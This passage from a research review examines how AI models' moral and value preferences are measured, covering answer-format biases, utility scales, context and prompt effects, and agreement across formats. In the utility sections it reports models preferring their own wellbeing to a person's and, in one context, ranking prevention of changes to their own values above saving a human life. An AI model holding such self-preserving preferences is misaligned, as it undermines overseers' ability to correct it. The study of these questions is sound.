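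The dilemmas on which a model changed its letter are more informative. Extremity on those was 0.62 for Opus and 0.87 for Sonnet, far from neutral. These figures probably overstate how strong the models' preferences are overall, because a firm preference makes a change of letter more likely. Won and colleagues warn against using them in place of the full average.

They also decline to call the reasoning-enabled reading the model's true value. A locked answer is not a valid measure of value because it doesn't depend on the values at stake. An answer that depends on the content is valid, but only for the conditions that produced it, and no set of conditions has special status. Their data support this caution, since Opus's extremity without reasoning rose from 0.66 to 0.82 when they translated the dilemmas into English.

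Some comparisons between models still hold despite position lock. GPT-5.5 and Grok-3 favoured opposite values by a clear margin on ten of the 18 dilemmas. Position lock can't produce such a disagreement, because a fully locked model scores 0.50 and favours neither value.

Examples in the prompt could change the index without changing the model's values. In Karanikolopoulos's word puzzles, a single example made Gemma answer by position less often. If examples had the same effect on moral dilemmas, the model would appear to have gained conviction. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have measured extremity with and without examples.

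### The letter, the word and the verdict

Yes-or-no questions are also hard to interpret because a model may favor the word "yes", the option listed first (often "yes"), or agreement with whatever the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these effects by asking models both whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it, changing whether yes or no came first, and replacing the two words with neutral labels such as A and B. The experiment collected 1.35 million answers from ten models in 23 configurations. Each bias can range from −1 to 1.

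Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest overall bias, at −0.91. Huang attributes −0.70 of it to the word "no" and −0.21 to a bias towards the last option. GPT-5.6-Luna's overall bias was only −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a bias of +0.42 towards affirming the proposition, whether that meant approving or opposing the action. In an ordinary yes-or-no test, a bias towards affirming can cancel a bias towards the word "no". Reversing the options and the question doesn't reveal this, because "yes" always affirms the proposition.

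Like the effect of examples, these biases change more answers when a model has no strong view. Huang had the models rate both courses of action on graded scales, and computed a stance θ from −1 to 1. The probability of choosing a course in the two versions of a question is then

p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here σ turns log-odds into a probability, m is the push from the wording or position, and s describes how gradually the answer changes as the stance changes. With invented values of m = 0.3 and s = 0.2, a model with a weak stance of 0.1 chooses the course 88 percent of the time in one version and 27 percent in the other. With a stance of 0.9, the figures are almost 100 percent and 95 percent. A test of easy dilemmas would therefore make almost any model look robust.

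Huang found this problem in real results. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had little bias even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it, which is good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash also appeared unbiased, but only three dilemmas were close calls for it, and the fitted equation showed two large pushes in opposite directions.

Tjuatja and colleagues found that uncertain models were less likely to react to changes in a question. Their conflict with Huang may be partly due to the age of their models and partly to how they measured uncertainty. They used the spread of answers to one version of a question, and by that measure a model that chooses an option by its letter rather than its content looks certain.

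Reasoning reduces some of these biases but not others. At maximum effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost nearly all of its bias towards the last option but kept its bias towards a particular word. Swapping the options' positions can't remove cues such as length or wording, because they move with the answer. In the value questions that *GYROval* (2026) analyses, the second option is on average longer and more hedged, so a model that favours cautious wording would tend to choose it in either position.

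Position effects are sometimes small. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas with ten options each, in balanced order, and found a negligible effect of position (at most 0.088 on Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1). But the analysis pooled all 17 models, so some models' preference for early options could have cancelled out other models' preference for late ones.

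### Letting a model decline to choose

A forced choice records weak and strong preferences in the same way. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied what happens when models may also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". They tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To measure stated preferences, they asked each model to compare two named values in the abstract. To measure revealed preferences, they asked it to choose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, and counted each choice as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other. This gave two rankings of the values for each model, which they compared using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical and around 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

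When neutral answers were allowed in the abstract comparisons, models answered neutrally between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time. In the concrete dilemmas, the rate of neutral answers varied widely between model families, and the 8-billion-parameter Mistral models were neutral almost every time. Mahajan and colleagues excluded neutral answers from the rankings.

When the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas both forced a choice, the correlation between them for Llama-3.1-405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when only the abstract comparisons allowed neutral answers, probably because neutral answers remove the weakest comparisons. The models always gave their most probable answer, so without a neutral option, a value that won narrowly counted as much as one that won easily.

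The rise also changed a conclusion about capability. Among 16 models with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, more capable models had better-matched rankings under the mixed format (correlation 0.58). There was no clear relationship when every question forced a choice.

When both measures allowed neutral answers, the correlation between stated values and choices fell to around zero or below for many models. This doesn't show that the two conflict. If a model is neutral in 98 percent of 3,000 dilemmas, only 60 choices remain for ranking 16 values, and the ranking will be mostly noise. Those 60 dilemmas are also unlikely to be typical, since the model took a side in them when it was usually neutral. Mahajan and colleagues accept that the correlation is an unreliable summary in such cases.

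Finally, they tried to close the gap with a system prompt that listed the 16 values in the order the model had given and told it always to follow the higher-ranked one. A few small models improved modestly, but many got worse, including the Claude models. Models in Yuan and colleagues' study had followed a stated priority much more reliably when the prompt named only the two values in conflict. Here, a model had to work out which of the 16 values supported each action before it could apply the ranking. A gap between stated and revealed preferences may therefore partly reflect difficulty in connecting values to actions.

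### Refusals and missing answers

Some models decline to choose even when the format doesn't offer that option. In Won and colleagues' experiment, Opus refused on 74 of 720 draws through the API, sometimes explaining that a single letter would distort a judgement that depended on the situation. It never refused through the command-line program, and adding a system prompt for an AI agent eliminated the refusals through the API too. A study that used only the command-line program would have missed this objection to the format.

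Refusals can also be misrecorded as choices. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined or hedged in 26 of 40 replies, writing for instance that it could not reduce the choice to A or B. Won and colleagues' first program searched the whole reply for a letter, so it recorded a choice when it found one in such a sentence. The resulting data falsely showed a position lock.

Few-shot examples may have a similar effect to forced choice. Ten examples that all end in a choice between truth and loyalty show that "it depends" is not an expected reply. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, the selection of examples changed how often a model called a dilemma irresolvable.

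Excluding neutral answers could distort a comparison with zero-shot results. Suppose a model answers 100 dilemmas zero-shot, choosing truth in 30 and loyalty in 10 and staying neutral in 60. With examples in the prompt, it chooses truth in 50 and loyalty in 45 and stays neutral in 5. Truth's share of the decided answers falls from 75 to 53 percent, which could look like a loss of honesty even if no dilemma moved from truth to loyalty. The examples may have only made the model decide cases on which it had been neutral. Reporting neutral answers separately would show their drop from 60 to 5.

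### Whether forced choices reveal priorities or create them

Khan and colleagues give the strongest example of an answer format creating an apparent priority. An earlier study had forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries, and reported that it valued American lives less than Chinese ones and Chinese lives less than Pakistani ones. Khan and colleagues instead offered a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose the middle for every pair, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. When they removed the midpoint, GPT-4o again favored some countries over others. They conclude that such answers are largely constructed in response to the question.

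The opposing argument is that the midpoint can hide a leaning that would affect a model's behaviour. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) makes this case with tests of social bias. In one format, a model says whether a school should hire Mary, and separately whether it should hire James. In the other, it must pick one of the two. On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-70B showed almost no preference between men and women when judging them separately, but chose the woman in about 88 percent of direct comparisons.

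Marcuzzi and colleagues then added the option "Prefer not to answer" and looked only at the remaining choices. They report that these were about as skewed as before, and conclude that a high rate of neutral answers does not prove fairness. The skew did persist on benchmarks where models seldom used the option. On BBQ, where models used it in 80 to nearly 100 percent of cases, the skew among the remaining answers fell in nine of ten models. For Llama-3.1-70B on the hiring-style benchmark, it fell from 0.77 to 0.33 on a scale where 1 means always choosing the same group. Their general finding therefore fits least well when neutral answers are common, which is the situation their conclusion is about, although the remaining answers are then a small and unusual sample.

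When told to answer at random, Llama-3.1-70B kept nearly all of its preference for women (0.72), which is hard to explain if the question alone had created it. But GPT-OSS-120B's skew on a stereotype benchmark fell from 0.65 to 0.03 under the same instruction. Even a persistent skew doesn't always reflect a value. One of the benchmarks asks which group is more likely to have made a toxic remark, and an answer may reflect a belief about how often each group makes such remarks.

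Marcuzzi and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning increases bias in direct comparisons, based on an average over both orders of the options. Won and colleagues' result complicates this finding, because a model that picks the same letter in both orders when it can't reason would look perfectly fair on that average. GPT-OSS-120B had a skew of 0.00 on the stereotype benchmark without reasoning and 0.65 with it. Reasoning may have created the preference, or it may have revealed an existing one by stopping the model from choosing by position. Counting how often the model chose the same letter in both orders would help to distinguish these explanations.

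Forced-choice formats and formats that allow a neutral answer partly measure different things. Suppose a model's log-odds favour truth by 0.3. Forced to choose, it picks truth 57 percent of the time. If it can answer neutrally and does so whenever the log-odds favour either side by less than 1, it will choose the midpoint every time. Both the weak preference and the model's unwillingness to act on it are real. The rise in correlation that Mahajan and colleagues observed is consistent with this, because dropping the neutral cases should leave the stronger preferences.

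Developers train models to avoid taking sides on some subjects, so a neutral answer on those subjects is weak evidence of how strongly a model leans. Marcuzzi and colleagues found no reliable link between how often a model used the neutral option and how skewed its forced choices were. Models also don't choose such an option merely because it is available. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), four models never picked "none of the above" when a correct option existed. When no correct option existed, three of them picked it in 56 to 61 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it in 3 percent. Those problems had right answers, so models may stay neutral on moral questions for different reasons.

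Fixed choices are also defended on the practical ground that they allow consistent comparisons on a large scale. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Political Compass for this reason and limits its conclusions to positions on that test. This is reasonable for tracking changes in one model under fixed conditions, but it is weaker support for claims about what the model would otherwise say. *GYROval* cites a warning from survey research that forced choice "may substitute one type of response effect for another".

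A forced choice is useful evidence of which way a model leans if the model picks the same answer when the options are reordered. It is poor evidence that the model would act on that leaning when it isn't forced to choose. A chatbot told about the brother's affair can say that the right course depends on the family, but an AI agent handling the sister's messages has to either send the brother something or send nothing, and if it declines to choose, the secret is kept.

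## System prompts and the task around the question

A deployed model rarely receives a dilemma in isolation. The question may follow a system prompt that sets a role, come up while the model is drafting an article, or end a user's account of a bad week. If a model has one set of values, this context should have little effect on which outcomes it prefers. The strongest evidence that models have one set of values comes from research that collects thousands of forced choices from a model and fits a single scale of value to them all.

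### One scale for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues showed 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500 possible ones, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked each model which outcome it preferred, allowed only A or B as an answer, and presented each pair ten times in each order.

The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of each outcome varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ, with a standard deviation σ, and that the outcome with the higher utility at that moment wins:

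P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability, so a distance of zero gives 50 percent. As an invented example, suppose the discovery of a new species has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, while receiving $10 has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The means differ by 0.6 and the combined noise is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the language model prefers the new species 73 percent of the time. Halving both standard deviations would raise that to 88 percent with the means unchanged.

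The noise term includes any variation in choices that the scale doesn't capture. If a model tended to choose an outcome when writing news articles and to reject it when writing video scripts, a scale fitted to both sets of choices would give that outcome a middling mean and a large σ, so a consistent effect of the task would look like chance.

Within a single kind of prompt, the scale fits well. For GPT-4o, it correctly predicted 92 percent of the choices left out of the fitting, compared with 50 percent for a simulated random respondent. Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge also made more predictable choices (correlation 0.76). In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their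 highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. Random answers, or answers that depended only on the position of the options, would not produce these results.

Mazeika and colleagues also interpret position lock more charitably. GPT-4o answered A in whichever order they listed $3,000 and a car, but it chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They argue that models learn to repeat a letter to express indifference, and their scales predicted choices better once they averaged over both orders. However, a constant bias towards A would produce the same pattern, because it would decide the answer only when the model had little preference between the options.

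To test whether the scale was robust, the researchers translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, reworded them, relabelled the options, and placed them after long software-engineering logs. They reported that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across all versions. But none of the changes altered who was supposed to be answering or the purpose of the answer.

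In another experiment, the researchers began the prompt with a line such as "You are Joe Biden" and fitted a separate scale for each politician. The scales for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. This wasn't a failure, because the researchers wanted the model to imitate these people. But it means that a single line can replace one scale with a very different one, and that we can't tell from a good fit whether the scale belongs to the model or to the character in the prompt.

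### Exchange rates between outcomes

A utility scale can also suggest how much of one thing a model would give up for another. For each good, such as lives saved in a particular country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of N units:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Setting two such curves equal gives an exchange rate. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's.

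These exchange rates magnify small differences in utility. Suppose the utility curves for countries X and Y have the same slope, a = 0.5, and the curve for Y is 1.15 higher. The two utilities are equal when ln(Nx/Ny) = 1.15/0.5 = 2.3, so ten lives in X are worth one in Y. If another prompt narrowed the gap to 0.8, the rate would fall to five to one. Two prompts can therefore produce almost perfectly correlated utilities but very different exchange rates.

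The answer format also affects which preferences a model shows. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's preferences between lives in different countries disappeared when it could answer "no preference".

### The same choices inside a writing task

Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the scale would hold when the surrounding task changed. They compared plain questions with four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script. They named the task in a line at the top of the prompt and, in another line after the options, told the model to reason within that task. The model could write up to 768 tokens before its choice. The five models made more than 1.2 million choices.

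Their first experiment used 15 countries and six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which of two countries has better vibes or cooler people. The other two were closer to matters of fact: which is more democratic, and which has the higher life expectancy. The researchers compared every pair of contexts for each model and question, and 37 percent of the 300 comparisons showed a statistically significant shift.

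The control tests used only Llama-3.3-70B. Rewording the prompt produced a significant shift in 3 of 30 tests (10 percent), and changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, did so in 5 percent. On the same model, the surrounding task shifted 22 of 60 comparisons (37 percent). At the usual significance threshold, about 5 percent of tests would show a shift by chance, so temperature had no visible effect, and the three shifts from rewording could also be chance.

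Trhlik and colleagues conclude that the surrounding task matters most where there is no objective answer. Their counts support this for only some models.

| Model | Shifts on matters of taste (of 40) | Shifts on matters of fact (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 14 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted more often on matters of fact, including six of ten comparisons of life expectancy between countries. A model's values can hardly explain those shifts. The surrounding task may affect how well the model recalls facts. The test may also be sensitive enough to detect trivial changes, since each context supplied up to 4,200 choices per question.

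The size of the shifts supports the researchers' conclusion better than the number of shifts does. They measured the gap between the average ranks of Global North and Global South countries. Across contexts, this gap moved by 1.9 places out of 15 on matters of taste, but only 0.4 on matters of fact.

### A high correlation with many changes of rank

In the second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the utility study with 50 outcomes, covering human lives, money, animals, world events, AI agency and the model's own survival. They fitted a separate Thurstonian scale for each context. The rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

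These figures are compatible because a rank correlation over a wide range of outcomes can hide a lot of local movement. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places an outcome moves and n is the number of outcomes. With 50 outcomes and a correlation of 0.96, the squared movements add up to about 833, or 17 per outcome, which corresponds to a typical move of about four places. The correlation stays high because every context puts nuclear war far below a small debt. High correlations in the earlier robustness checks, which used 500 equally varied outcomes, could hide local changes in the same way.

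Much of the change in ranking was between similar outcomes. When the researchers ranked only the outcomes about human lives, the correlation between the two most different contexts averaged 0.71 across models and was 0.42 for Qwen3-30B. They also name self-preservation as one of the least stable subjects, partly because its outcomes shifted relative to outcomes on other subjects. Three of the five models put the self-preservation outcomes themselves in the same order in every context.

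For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one death in that region when tested in the school-essay context. It did so for two regions in the vlog context and for none in the other three contexts. Safety evaluators who used only plain questions would have missed this ranking, and those who used only school essays would have reported it as the model's general preference.

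Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates between outcomes changed by a median factor of 2.47, averaged across the five models. For each pair of outcomes, they divided one mean utility by the other in all five contexts, then compared the largest ratio with the smallest. The models' medians ranged from 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

This is probably the least secure of their main results. The calculation differs from the one that produced the exchange rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life, since it doesn't use curves fitted to different quantities. Ratios also become unstable when the denominator is close to zero. If an outcome's utility falls from 0.10 to 0.05, every ratio with that outcome in the denominator doubles, even though the utility has barely changed. The largest of five noisy estimates will also always exceed the smallest, even if the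 surrounding task has no effect. The tests of rewording and temperature covered the country rankings, so they don't show how much of the 2.47 is noise.

The exchange rate between money and human life may be a fairer comparison, because the researchers fixed the denominator at either $1 million or $100 million. That rate still varied by a median factor of 1.89.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more coherent preferences, while Trhlik and colleagues found that the smallest Llama model was least sensitive to the surrounding task and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was most sensitive. Both findings can be true despite their apparent conflict, because a capable model could answer very consistently within a school essay and within a Reddit post, but use a different scale in each. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but coherence in one context doesn't guarantee the same preferences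 in another.

### Whether the writing task changes the question

The obvious objection is that a model writing a vlog script is writing words for someone else to say on camera, not answering a question about its own preferences. It may choose whatever that speaker would say or the audience would enjoy, just as a human speechwriter can praise different countries in different speeches without changing their mind about any of them.

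Trhlik and colleagues say they chose writing tasks because, unlike an instruction to play a character, a task doesn't change who the model is supposed to be. That is hard to accept for the vlog, since they also say it makes the model speak as the user. But the vlog doesn't explain their results on utilities. Averaged over pairs of contexts, rank changed significantly in about 18 percent of cases when the pair included the vlog, and in about 25 percent when both contexts were among the other four. The plain question and the Reddit post differed most, at 34 percent.

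A broader version of the objection still applies, because a Reddit post and a school essay also have an implied author and an audience. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preference from a change in the model's estimate of what the user expects, but say their claims about context hold whatever the cause.

Their data also support their view that the plain prompt is itself a context. Without a writing task, the models reasoned in a formal style closer to a school essay than to a vlog, and hedged more than in any other context. On the utility questions, the plain prompt produced the second most unusual rankings, after Reddit, so a researcher who treats it as neutral is using one of the less typical conditions.

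Which context gives the best evidence depends on the claim. A publisher who wants to know whether a model's articles will favour rich countries should test it on articles, since the bias affects readers the same way whether it reflects the model's preference or its idea of journalism. A researcher who wants to know whether the model itself prefers one outcome has to separate the two. One way would be to keep the vlog in the prompt but vary the question, asking in one version what the script should say and in another what the model would recommend to the user. If only the script changed with the context, the speechwriter explanation would look right.

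### Prompts that name a value

A system prompt can change an answer more directly by telling the model which value to favour. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) tested a similar instruction, which they call a Value Anchor. It told the model to "answer as a person that is" committed to a particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws. They placed it in the questionnaire's instructions, but a developer could put the same line in a system prompt.

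The questionnaire has 57 items covering 19 values. In people, these values form a circle. People who care about independence also tend to care about novelty, which is next to it, and to care less about conformity, which is opposite. Rozen and colleagues ran each prompt 300 times on each of six models, mapped the correlations between the values, and measured each map's distance from the human one, with 0 being a perfect match.

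At temperature zero, Gemini Pro's distance was 0.87 with the ordinary instructions and 0.11 with the Value Anchor. GPT-4's distance fell from 0.92 to 0.23. The anchor usually gave the closest match, though a short invented biography worked about as well for GPT-4, with a distance of 0.25.

Naming a single value in the prompt changed the ratings of many others. The named value received the highest rating, values near it on the circle also scored highly, and those opposite it scored lowest. The prompt didn't mention those other values, so the models must have given them ratings that fit a plausible person with the named value. This resembles the Bayesian account of examples, but the prompt explicitly called for a person, so the result doesn't show whether a model infers a loyal character or only a rule from ten examples of loyalty.

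Rozen and colleagues conclude that models can't be treated as individuals with coherent values, based on the poor match under the ordinary instructions. The correlations are weak evidence for this, because the human circle comes from differences between thousands of people, and one person who took the questionnaire 300 times wouldn't produce it either. Better evidence is that models sometimes gave inconsistent answers to items that measured the same value.

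A prompt can also name a value and fail to promote it. In *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) tried to steer GPT-4-turbo on everyday dilemmas with system prompts based on OpenAI's published principles for its models. For each principle, they wrote one prompt favouring its supporting values and another favouring the opposing ones. For the principle of protecting privacy, the opposing values included transparency.

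They concluded that the prompts were generally ineffective. In the two cases they describe in detail, however, the model's choices moved towards the supporting values under both prompts, including the one meant to push the other way. Perhaps any mention of the conflict made the model more likely to choose what its training favoured, although the experiment didn't test this.

The scores for those two principles came from very few choices. Before the steering, the model had chosen transparency six times and privacy three, so a few different answers could have changed the result. GPT-4-turbo is also several generations old, and other models from the same period usually followed the stated priority in Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas.

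Examples may also have different effects under different system prompts, as earlier answers did in one of Armstrong's models. To estimate that interaction in the working equation, researchers would need to test each set of examples under several system prompts.

### Who is asking, and in what words

A model's stated preferences may also depend on who is asking. Trhlik and colleagues cite the system card (a safety and testing report) that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By their account, the model's pairwise preferences changed substantially depending on who asked and how, but the test covered only one model family and a narrow scenario about the model's welfare.

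In a much broader test, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (*Framing the Narrative*, 2026) asked ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, about contentious political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They varied the question's political vocabulary, the assumptions built into it, and a description of the user. The models answered on a five-point scale. In the vocabulary and assumptions tests, they also wrote free-text replies, which other language models scored.

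To test vocabulary, the researchers wrote two versions of the same question with words that opposing sides tend to use, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Answers to the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points, in the direction expected from the wording. The answers fell on opposite sides of the issue in 16.9 percent of pairs for the seven models with publicly available weights, and in 4.2 percent for the three closed models. Among the closed models, when answers were multiple-choice, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9 percent of pairs and the other two in less than 1 percent.

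The researchers don't claim that the paired terms are exact synonyms. "Illegal" draws attention to a broken law, which might be a reason to answer differently. Even so, a researcher's unconsidered choice of term could have changed which side of the debate some of these models appeared to take. The effect varied by topic, from 0.28 points on immigration to 1.10 on the war in Gaza.

Built-in assumptions had a larger effect, averaging 1.14 points. For example, one version of a question might mention pressure on public services and the other migrants' contribution to the economy. In the multiple-choice format, each version was a separate statement to agree or disagree with, so a habit of agreeing could produce part of this gap. The researchers reversed the scoring for one side, so a model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything scores 4 on one statement and 2 on the other, and appears to move by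 two points even if it has no political view. The vocabulary test avoids this problem because both versions ask the same question in the same direction. The free-text replies didn't use an agreement scale, and the effect of assumptions was usually larger in them, at 1.02 to 2.21 points for the seven open models.

For the third treatment, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put a short biography of the user before ordinary survey questions. Calling the user liberal or conservative moved every model they analysed towards that user's side. The gap between the liberal and conservative biographies ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect.

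A survey question that follows a description of a person can look like a request to answer for that person, so this result may not be flattery. Missing replies also complicate it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59 percent of these prompts and failed more often when the user was conservative, so the researchers left it out of this analysis.

Few-shot examples can contain all three kinds of signal. Examples from a political forum bring its vocabulary and assumptions into the prompt, and they suggest what sort of person is asking. A model might respond to any of these even if the answers in the examples favoured both sides equally. This is an inference, since the study didn't include few-shot examples.

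### Stories that should make no difference

The changes so far all gave the model some reason to answer differently. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* tests context that gives as little reason as possible. The researchers collected 30 short stories and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. A story might describe a picnic, getting ready for work, or a foul smell. They tested whether this material changed models' moral judgements, mainly in small models with 3 to 4 billion parameters but also in GPT-4.1.

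In one test, models read the story just before choosing between two actions. Across 680 ambiguous dilemmas, the story changed the probability of choosing an action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of story. These averages count changes in either direction, so they don't show that the stories favoured any particular value.

The direction is clearer on 687 easier cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant stories lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the moral action by an average of 30 points compared with no story. But compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered it by no more than about 9 points in any model. Most of Llama's drop must therefore have come from adding an unrelated story, whatever its tone.

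The emotional tone of the stories mattered much more when the models judged other people's behaviour. Unpleasant stories raised the probability that Gemma-3-4B would call an everyday action wrong by 48 points compared with no story, and by 53 points compared with a neutral one. On longer disputes from Reddit, the stories still changed the verdicts, but not in a consistent direction.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made some of them more sensitive. Letting Qwen3-4B reason first also made little difference. In one case, its reasoning went from an earlier bad experience to the user's likely mood, and then to how someone in that mood would act. As with the vlog script, the model may have been predicting what the person would do instead of judging what they should do. A story about a foul smell could be useful evidence for that prediction, even though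 it is irrelevant to what the person should do.

The effects were consistently smaller in GPT-4.1, so current large models may not shift by 30 or 50 points. GPT-4o's utilities also stayed stable after long software logs, which suggests that irrelevant text affects larger models less. But those logs were technical and had little emotional content, and the researchers compared the utilities by correlation, which wouldn't change if every outcome's utility shifted by the same amount.

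Worked examples of moral dilemmas are often unpleasant stories. Ten dilemmas about affairs, debts and betrayals might make a model judge the brother more harshly even without their answers. A researcher could check this by including the same ten stories with the answers removed. If the model still became more likely to urge a confession, the stories would be causing the shift, and comparing the full examples only with a zero-shot prompt would misestimate the answers' effect.

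## Do ratings, choices, free text and real conversations agree?

Most of the artefacts described so far are specific to one kind of prompt. Position lock, for instance, can determine whether a model chooses A or B, but it can't affect free-text advice, which has no letters to choose from. If a model favours truth when it rates the two actions separately, when it chooses between them and when it writes advice to the sister, position lock is a poor explanation for the agreement.

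Psychologists have used this logic since a 1959 paper by Campbell and Fiske. As *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) summarises it, different methods should agree when they measure the same trait (convergent validity) and agree less when they measure different traits (discriminant validity). *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) applies the idea to language models by splitting a result into three parts:

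observed score = trait + method + error

Suppose models' loyalty scores vary because of real leanings (variance 1), a habit tied to the format, such as choosing B (variance 3), and noise (variance 1). These numbers are invented. Two multiple-choice tests that trigger the same habit would correlate at (1 + 3)/5 = 0.8. A multiple-choice test and a free-text test with an equally strong but unrelated habit would correlate at only 1/5 = 0.2. The lower correlation is a much better guide to how far the scores reflect real leanings, because those leanings account for only a fifth of the variance in each test.

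A good test of agreement needs methods that differ in more than their statistics. Alexander and Kling got matching results when they reanalysed their models' votes with several estimators, but they call this a weak test because every estimator used the same raw answers. Asking for a maximum tax instead of a vote was a harder test, and GPT-4o mini failed it in much the same way as Claude Haiku 4.5.

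Few-shot examples can invalidate a comparison between formats. Ten examples that favour loyalty, placed before a rating, a choice and a request for advice, could push all three responses towards loyalty. The formats would then agree because of the examples.

### Ratings and choices on the same dilemmas

Chetvergov and colleagues made the fullest comparison, using 5,144 situations from four existing collections and 35 configurations, each a model with fixed settings. They gave the four collections equal weight because one supplied 3,000 situations and another 104. In separate prompts, each model rated the prepared responses individually, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", and chose between pairs of them shown in both orders. Each model also answered the situation in its own words, without seeing the prepared responses.

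To compare ratings with choices, the researchers gave a choice 1 point if the model picked the response it had rated higher, 0 if it picked the lower one, and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. Ratings predicted choices in 10 of the 17 configurations with usable data. The median of those ten configurations' average scores was 0.73, and the highest was 0.86, for Qwen3.6 27B.

In the other seven configurations, choices also tended to follow ratings in all four collections, and each overall effect was statistically significant. These configurations missed the researchers' standard because they gave too few valid replies.

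The remaining 18 configurations had too much missing data for a comparison. The instruction-tuned Ministral 3 14B gave valid ratings throughout but practically no valid choices, and the base version of Qwen2.5 7B did the opposite. How researchers count missing replies can change the result. Suppose a model gives usable replies to 30 percent of situations and picks its higher-rated response in 90 percent of those. Counting the missing replies as mismatches would lower its score to 27 percent, while counting them as coin tosses would make it 62 percent. The 90 percent figure could also mislead, because the situations the model answered may be unusual. The researchers' 80 percent threshold for valid data limits that risk.

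This is fairly strong evidence that the ten models react consistently to something in the responses. No one had to interpret free text, and showing both orders guards against a simple position effect. But the ratings and choices used the same wording, so a model that favors cautious phrasing would rate a cautious response highly and choose it, whatever value it expressed. The choices were also forced, and the match between stated and revealed preferences can change considerably when models are allowed to answer neutrally.

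Option order still affected how often models chose A in all 18 configurations with enough data to test it. Ten leaned towards A and eight leaned away from it. Ministral 8B chose A 66 percent of the time, while Llama 3 8B chose it 39 percent of the time. Because the leanings went both ways, the median rate was only 2 percentage points above an even split, and an average across models would have hidden most of the effect.

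### Free text and its scorers

To compare free answers with ratings, researchers need a person or a program to decide which values the answers express. Chetvergov and colleagues used a program that scores text on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten broad values, such as security and benevolence. They ranked the ten values for each model in each format and compared the rankings.

| Formats compared | Median rank correlation |
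|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 |

With ten values, a correlation of 0.73 means a value typically moves about two places between rankings, and 0.43 means about three. If the rankings were unrelated, it would move about four. Part of the 0.73 comes from using the same prepared responses, with the same value labels, for both the ratings and the choices. The free answers are a more independent check, and the agreement there is much weaker.

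Some of that weakness may come from the scorer. The researchers compared five ways of scoring the free answers. The main scorer found no value in 47 percent of them, while another found several values in nearly every answer. One alternative scorer ranked universalism among the three most prominent values, but the main scorer ranked it in the bottom two. These two scorers don't measure quite the same thing, because one detects whether a value is present and the other whether the text supports it.

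Three people then labelled the values in 200 of the answers and agreed moderately with one another. The researchers checked how often each scorer gave a higher score to a value that most annotators saw than to one they didn't. Guessing would give 50 percent. The main scorer got 58.5 percent, an alternative got 78 percent, and a third got 89 percent, though on only 91 of the answers. Chetvergov and colleagues point out that the main scorer wasn't designed to detect whether a value was merely present. Even so, a scorer that disagrees with human readers this often could make a consistent model look inconsistent.

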